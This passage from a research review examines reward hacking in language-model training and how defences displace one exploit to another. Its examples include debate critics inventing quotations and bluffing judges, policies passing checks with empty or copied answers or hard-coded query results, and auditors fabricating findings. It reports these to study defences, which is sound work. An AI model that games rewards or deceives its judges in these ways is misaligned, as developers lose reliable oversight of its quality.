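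But they drew new random errors each time, so the policy had no stable pattern to exploit. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model, and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter model. These were single runs, and the two models differed in more than how often they made mistakes. Still, a trained critic is probably more like the small model than like random reversals, because the critic can learn to cause the same mistake repeatedly.

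### Whether a lying critic matters

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because users will see only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A relentless critic also makes training more conservative, because an answer has to be very convincing to withstand the criticism.

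Wells and colleagues consider the same behaviour an important flaw in the protocol. Their critic always gained by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, gained nothing by being honest, and had the last word. They expect these incentives to produce similar behaviour in other models and on other tasks.

The two teams' views are closer than this suggests. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares only about the quality of the answers might accept a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues say their critic fell short of the lawyer they had in mind, because it used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer. They call this judge hacking and say it doesn't inspire confidence.

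DeepMind's position holds as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, but you can't confirm this from the reward alone. Suppose the proposer is right 60% of the time and the judge passes 14% of its answers. The judge could be passing 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, in which case training helps, or 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, in which case training makes the proposer worse.

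Disregarding what the critic does is also a problem because the same model plays both roles, so the team keeps the critic's weights after training even though it discards the critic's text. The blog post's main argument for debate is that rewarding a model for exploiting supervision mistakes could make it more broadly misaligned. Rewarding it for inventing quotations as a critic could have the same effect.

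The model might be dishonest only when it plays the critic, since a distinctive prompt introduces that role. Neither team reports testing whether its trained model became less honest outside that role, though the experiment would be fairly simple. Giving the critic separate weights would keep what it learns out of the model that people use.

The comparison with a lawyer also leaves out the rules lawyers work under. Lawyers may argue for a guilty client, but courts punish them for fabricating evidence. Most of the proposed remedies are meant to give the critic similar rules.

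### Ways to restrain the critic

Kenton and colleagues tried word limits, a rebuttal round and draws in training. The other remedies are still proposals.

Word limits have the best evidence, since accuracy stayed stable in all four of DeepMind's main debate runs. The team worries that the limits also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors. This effect was hard to see on competition problems, where different limits led to similar peaks. It could be much larger on a long program, where showing a flaw may mean following a value through several files. Wrong answers with flaws that take a page to explain would then pass more often than those with simple flaws, which is another way displacement can happen. A limit also doesn't change the critic's incentive to lie.

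Allowing draws in debate seems to have helped less. In preliminary runs, debate with draws did about as well as judge-only training, or worse, though the paper gives no details.

A rebuttal round gives the proposer a chance to expose false accusations. In DeepMind's runs, where the proposer spoke last, the rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but not with the standard one, and the critic kept bluffing. Wells and colleagues' four-turn version also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it and false rejections still rose. The order of turns may therefore matter more than their number, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Speaking last can also help a proposer that is wrong, as it seems to have done on Arcadia Alignment's Lean proofs.

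Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, so neither side can respond to the other's. This would remove the critic's last-mover advantage without giving it to the proposer. It wouldn't fully prevent a back-stab, because the critic could still save its accusation for the final statement, where the proposer couldn't answer it. To prevent that, the judge would need to disregard any accusation that first appeared in a final statement, and a weak judge might not do so reliably.

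The critic also keeps the advantage of moving second when statements are simultaneous. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can tailor its attack to the answer, while the proposer must write an answer that withstands any attack.

Another of Wells and colleagues' suggestions is a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. How well this works depends on how easy the judge already is to fool. Suppose a false accusation convinces the judge 80% of the time, the proposer exposes half of those that fail, and the critic earns 1 for winning and nothing for conceding. The average reward for a false accusation is then

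$$0.8-0.2\times0.5\times P$$

where $P$ is the penalty. Lying stops paying only when $P$ is above 8. But real critiques sometimes fail too. If a real one convinces the judge 60% of the time, and the judge wrongly calls half of the failures spurious, a penalty of 8 gives it an average reward of $0.6-0.4\times0.5\times8=-1$. The critic would then do better to concede even when it had found a real flaw.

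If the judge accepts only 20% of false accusations, any penalty above 0.5 would be enough to deter them, and real critiques would still earn a net reward. The penalty is therefore most useful when the judge is already hard to fool, or when something more reliable than the judge identifies spurious critiques.

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong rather than for general disagreement. A critic might have to supply an input on which a program fails, or numbers for which a claimed formula fails. This would rule out complaints that an answer only lacks rigour. They also suggest that the judge should name the strongest check that would decide between the two sides before it gives a verdict. Nobody has yet trained a critic this way against a weak judge. The value of a specific check also depends on the judge's ability to carry it out, as the faulty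 counterexample in Arcadia Alignment's tree problem shows.

Software can do some of this checking, such as running a test case to see whether a program fails on it. A quotation checker, like the one in DeepMind's 2024 experiments, could compare quotations with the proposer's text and catch those that DeepMind's critic invented. Kenton and colleagues don't report trying this in their debate training, although it would take little compute and would allow longer critiques without letting the critic misquote. The critic could still draw a false conclusion from an accurate quotation.

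## What other defences do to the choice of exploit

Defences other than critics can also change which exploit spreads. Penalising one kind of bad answer often makes another kind more common, and the policy can end up worse than it would have been without the penalty. Changing what earns reward in the first place has sometimes worked better. Most studies track too few kinds of exploit to show which became more common when another declined.

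### What counts as displacement

To define displacement exactly, let $q_k$ be the share of answers that use exploit $k$ after training without the defence, and $q_k^D$ the share after the same amount of training with it. A defence against exploit $j$ displaces hacking to exploit $k$ if it causes both of these changes:

$$q_j^D<q_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_k^D>q_k$$

If exploit $j$ shrinks and nothing else grows, the defence has simply reduced hacking.

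The definition compares two runs because some exploits grow late in training whatever the developer does. For example, Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never gave empty answers by itself, so they added some to its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. In two runs, the policy then started out answering "{" about 2.5% of the time and "Thought process:" about 0.6% of the time. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%.

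The more common "{" took hold first, by step 40 in both runs. "Thought process:" took hold at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced "{" by step 300. This happened without any defence, but if a developer had blocked "{" at step 45, the later rise of "Thought process:" would have looked like displacement. In the earlier worked example, impersonation likewise overtakes the shortcut as optimisation gets stronger.

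Displacement can also be harmless overall. Shares add up to 100%, so when one exploit disappears, the combined share of all other answers must rise. In the worked example, exposing impersonation made shortcuts far more common, but correct answers grew by the same factor. A defence does more damage if it also lowers the reward for good answers, because exploits then become more common relative to them.

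Good evidence of displacement therefore needs matched runs with and without the defence, a separate count of each exploit, and a check against ground truth. Several random seeds would also help, since runs with the same settings can produce different exploits.

The counts should group exploits by how they work, regardless of wording. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations that repeatedly patch the loopholes a model finds in a set of rules. When training continued for 100 rounds instead of 10, later answers often used the same loophole in language that complied with the patch. A detector that looked for the old wording would have missed these answers and recorded the patch as successful.

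### Blocking one exploit by rule

Lyu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of displacement. They repeated four earlier runs with the same judge, seed and starting policy, but automatically rejected one of the 14 kinds of empty answer. Some of the starting policies were rebuilt from the same recipe. A hidden answer checker confirmed which answers were wrong, and they counted each kind of empty answer separately.

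Two runs blocked the kind of exploit that the judge accepted most often. A different kind had taken hold first in the original runs, and it did so again, so closing the judge's worst loophole did not prevent the hacking. The other two runs blocked the kind that had originally taken hold first. Another kind replaced it both times, and the block delayed the start of hacking by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

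The team recorded its predictions before training. To estimate how many answers of each kind would be rewarded per step, it multiplied that kind's share of the starting policy's answers by the judge's acceptance rate for it and by the 256 answers sampled per step. The kind with the highest estimate took hold first in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted kind never grew. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted among the starting policy's answers overall, so training favoured it only slightly.

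These are matched runs, so they are good evidence that blocking one exploit can let another take its place. But only two runs blocked an exploit that had taken hold, the policy had just 1.5 billion parameters, and the team had planted all the exploits. The runs also don't show how much accuracy the patches saved.

Which errors a patch removes can matter more than how many it removes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question, and they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. When every question had a different wrong answer, 2.5% of the reward the model earned on a typical question came from wrong answers, and its accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, 16.0% of the reward came from wrong answers and accuracy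 was 84.0%.

The checker made the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the results differed because all the questions train the same weights. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one question, that answer loses reward on the other 63, which makes it less likely on every question. This doesn't happen to a wrong answer that the checker accepts on every question. Li and colleagues found that two patches that removed the same number of errors could lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart, and they recommend fixing the mistakes a model repeats across questions. The effect may differ in size in large models, and even here, results with the shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds.

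### Penalties for copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. A checking model decided whether the passages supported each sentence of an answer, and the reward was the share of supported sentences. This reward was meant to stop models from making unsupported claims.

Copying is an easy way to raise this reward. On one set of questions, ASQA, the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. If $s_a$ is the share of its own sentences that pass, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ the share of sentences it copies, then

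$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If, to use invented figures, 85% of the policy's own sentences pass and 96% of copied ones do, an answer earns 0.85 on average when the policy copies nothing and 0.96 when it copies everything.

The team tried two common defences, the usual KL penalty and a penalty for copied words. The run with the copying penalty apparently kept the KL penalty as well. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

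| | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | KL and copy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Words copied | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Exact match with known answers | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy copied most of its words and wrote very little. The penalty nearly returned copying to its starting level, but refusals and empty sentences became more common than in the run without it. This is displacement, although the penalty was still worth having, since exact match rose from 27.6 to 41.8. Pham and colleagues report that answers under the penalty were shorter than the untrained model's, but they were more than four times as long as those from the run without a penalty.

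The copy penalty did much more harm. It cut copying to 11.8%, but the policy then refused nearly two-thirds of questions, and exact match fell by more than half. The team had set the penalty at about $s_c-s_a$, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than an original one. This removed the advantage of copying, but empty sentences still passed the check almost every time, and refusals evidently did too. Empty sentences and refusals probably overlap, since a refusal says little beyond the question, so they may be the same exploit.

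The copy penalty also lowered the reward for good answers, much as bad critiques did in the worked example. An accurate answer often needs to repeat a phrase from its source, and even before training, more than a third of the words in the policy's answers came from the passages.

Results for the other models are less consistent. The table compares training with the KL penalty alone and with both penalties. Refusals and empty sentences are averages over five question sets, and exact match is for ASQA.

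| Model | Refusals | Empty sentences | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.3% → 79.7% | 32.2% → 82.3% | 41.8 → 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.9% → 28.1% | 53.8% → 36.3% | 36.2 → 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% → 7.0% | 25.5% → 29.6% | 34.5 → 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% → 7.5% | 20.5% → 28.3% | 32.4 → 25.8 |

Adding the copy penalty made refusals and empty sentences more common in three of the four models, though only slightly in the two Llama models. They became less common in Qwen3.5-4B, but the penalty had barely reduced copying in that model, from 22.7% to 19.7% of words, so there was little lost copying for other exploits to replace. Each setting was run only once, so the collapse of Qwen3.5-9B might not be typical.

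### Withholding credit instead of adding a penalty

Pham and colleagues' own defence, Authored-Sentence Credit, credits a sentence only if the policy didn't copy it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The policy therefore can't make up for copying less by writing empty sentences.

The method also scores each sentence separately. In ordinary training, every sentence shares the whole answer's score, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Ordinary training would hardly distinguish copied sentences from supported original ones. Among the sentences whose likelihood it would change, the team calculated that it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported original ones more likely.

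With the new method, Qwen3.5-9B copied 22.2% of words, down from 28.1% before training, and its share of empty sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%. Exact match was almost unchanged, at 44.9. The other three models also copied less and wrote fewer empty sentences. Human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported in one sample of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 33.2% before training.

Removing one test at a time gives more direct evidence. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words. Without the test for empty sentences, 19.1% of its sentences were empty, and the share of unsupported claims on one set of expert questions doubled. Evidently the exploits were still available to the model, and each test was suppressing one of them.

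The team also looked for disguised copying, in which sentences contain just too little copied text to fail the test. Such sentences had become slightly rarer. But the test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase still earns credit.

Refusals fell to 0.2%, which may hide a new problem. Some passages don't contain the answer, and on those questions a judge preferred the untrained model's refusals. The study counts refusals as a shortcut, so the drop looks like an improvement in its main results, and the defence can seem free of displacement even if the model now answers questions it should refuse.

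### Stricter checks

A stricter check can close a loophole without improving the policy. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) examines models that write database queries and earn reward when a query returns the right result. A policy can cheat by writing the expected answer into the query. The usual reward, which runs each query on one database, gave full marks to 54.1% of a prepared set of such hacks. Also running each query on hidden, altered copies of the database cut this to 1.9% and rejected none of 2,847 correct queries.

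After training with the stricter reward, however, only 9.0% of the policy's queries passed the study's full verification, compared with 12.7% after training with the usual reward. A second pair of runs showed no clear difference, and the stricter reward did slightly better on another benchmark. The policy may have rarely used the hacks, so closing the loophole had little effect. The stricter reward may also have given the policy fewer successes to learn from, the same problem that pushed Wu and Tang's models towards rewriting tests.

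Simple format checks can help when the exploit is crude. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to produce documents and spreadsheets. It could earn partial credit by saving plain text under a Word file name, because the grader read only the text. Training stayed stable when invalid files got no reward, but without this check reward collapsed after step 40. The experiment tracked reward and the randomness of the policy's output, neither of which measures whether valid files with poor content became more common.

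### Training an auditor

Pairwise judging, where the judge picks the better of two answers, is a larger change. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used it at Anthropic to train Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions other models to uncover unwanted behaviour.

The first two rewards scored one investigation at a time. One measured how concerning the auditor's findings were, using ordinary production models as targets. The other was pass-or-fail and used targets whose hidden instructions contained a planted behaviour for the auditor to find. The auditor hacked both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had never established.

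Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This was more robust, but they also had to include harmless targets with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. If every target is hiding something, an auditor loses nothing by always reporting a problem. In the best setup, harmless targets made up half of each training batch. The auditor's audit quality reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. Its investigations also became more realistic, although realism wasn't rewarded separately.

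The team used a model to summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped similar summaries into 14 types to see what the auditors had learned. The pass-or-fail reward produced aggressive and manipulative auditing. The reward for concerning findings led the auditor to pressure targets into confessing, or to fail outright. The best pairwise auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses.

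This is good evidence that the reward affects which exploit a policy learns, since all the auditors started from the same model and the team sorted their strategies the same way. It is weaker evidence about pairwise judging itself, because the reward for concerning findings came with different targets, so only the pass-or-fail reward is a close comparison. A strategy label also doesn't show whether a particular finding was false, since an aggressive auditor may still find a real problem.

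Correct answers didn't restrain DeepMind's critic in the same way, because the critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a correct answer. Harmless targets restrain the auditor only if it loses reward for false alarms.

### Why pairwise judging failed in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues tried pairwise judging before settling on debate. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, and its choice earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to convince the judge. But the policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that graded solutions separately, even though both setups used the same number of verdicts.

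The team's explanation is that the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. The format made this worse, because a pair often contains no difference in correctness to detect. If a fraction $a$ of solutions are right and the two are independent, exactly one is right with probability

$$2a(1-a)$$

When the policy is 70% accurate, 42% of pairs contain one right and one wrong solution. In the other 58%, both solutions are right or both are wrong, but the judge must still choose one. A judge that graded two right solutions separately would usually give both a high score, leaving little difference to train on. Pairwise judging gives one of them full reward and the other nothing, often because of tone or layout. A wrong solution written in the same style can then win. The problem grows as the policy improves, because at 90% accuracy only 18% of pairs contain one right and one wrong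 solution.

Two auditors may both find a planted behaviour, but one may have tested it carefully while the other guessed. A judge that prefers the careful investigation rewards something the developers want. On a mathematics problem with a single right answer, preferring one correct solution to another has no such value unless the explanations matter too.

Pairwise judging therefore seems to strengthen whatever the judge prefers, which helps when the judge prefers better answers. This would explain both results, but the tasks, models and judges all differed, so nobody has tested it directly. DeepMind's pairwise experiment was also preliminary and had no held-out problems. A direct test could allow ties, or ignore pairs where the judge would accept both answers or reject both, and check whether hacking slowed.

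Other results don't settle the question. Liu and colleagues also used a pairwise judge to train the policy that invented requirements. In story writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 7.5 after training with pairwise rewards, compared with 13.6 for an alternative method and 11.5 before training. But it also introduced a curriculum, a planned progression in the training material, so either change could have reduced the repetition.

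Kenton and colleagues also tried making solutions easier to check. They told the policy to write numbered steps, limited the characters in each, and penalised violations. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. The team thinks following the format took capacity away from the mathematics. Short steps might also have made it easier for the policy to leave out a difficult part of the argument. The team didn't study the transcripts in detail, so we don't know which exploits became more common in either experiment.

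### How the defences compare

The table compares these defences with training a critic. "Not counted" means that the study didn't measure which other exploits became more common.

| Defence | Exploit that shrank | Exploit that grew | Effect on true quality | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained with the policy | Impersonating the judge or critic | False accusations by the critic; the proposer's other exploits not counted | Higher peak accuracy that lasted | Moderate: seven runs, but different learning rates |
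| Rejecting one kind of empty answer | The rejected kind | Another kind of empty answer | Not reported; hacking began 10 to 20 steps later | Good for displacement, but only two relevant runs |
| KL penalty on answers from passages | Copying and very short answers | Refusals and empty sentences | Much better than with no penalty | Moderate: matched, but one run each |
| Copy penalty added to the KL penalty | Copying | Refusals and empty sentences in three of four models | Worse in three of four models | Moderate: one run per model |
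| Credit only for original, supported sentences | Copying and empty sentences | None found, but possibly answering when it should refuse | Fewer unsupported claims, similar exact match | Fairly good: four models and human checks |
| Hidden copies of a database | Hard-coded answers, in tests of the reward | Not counted | No better, and possibly worse | Moderate on quality, weak on displacement |
| Rejecting invalid files | Plain text saved as a Word file | Not counted | Not reported; training was more stable | Weak |
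| Pairwise judging of audits | Invented or unsupported findings | False alarms, unless training included harmless targets | Better audits | Moderate: some comparisons also changed the targets |
| Pairwise judging of mathematics | None identified | Not counted | Faster hacking | Weak: preliminary |
| Numbered steps in mathematics | None identified | Not counted | Lower peak accuracy and a faster decline | Moderate on accuracy, none on displacement |
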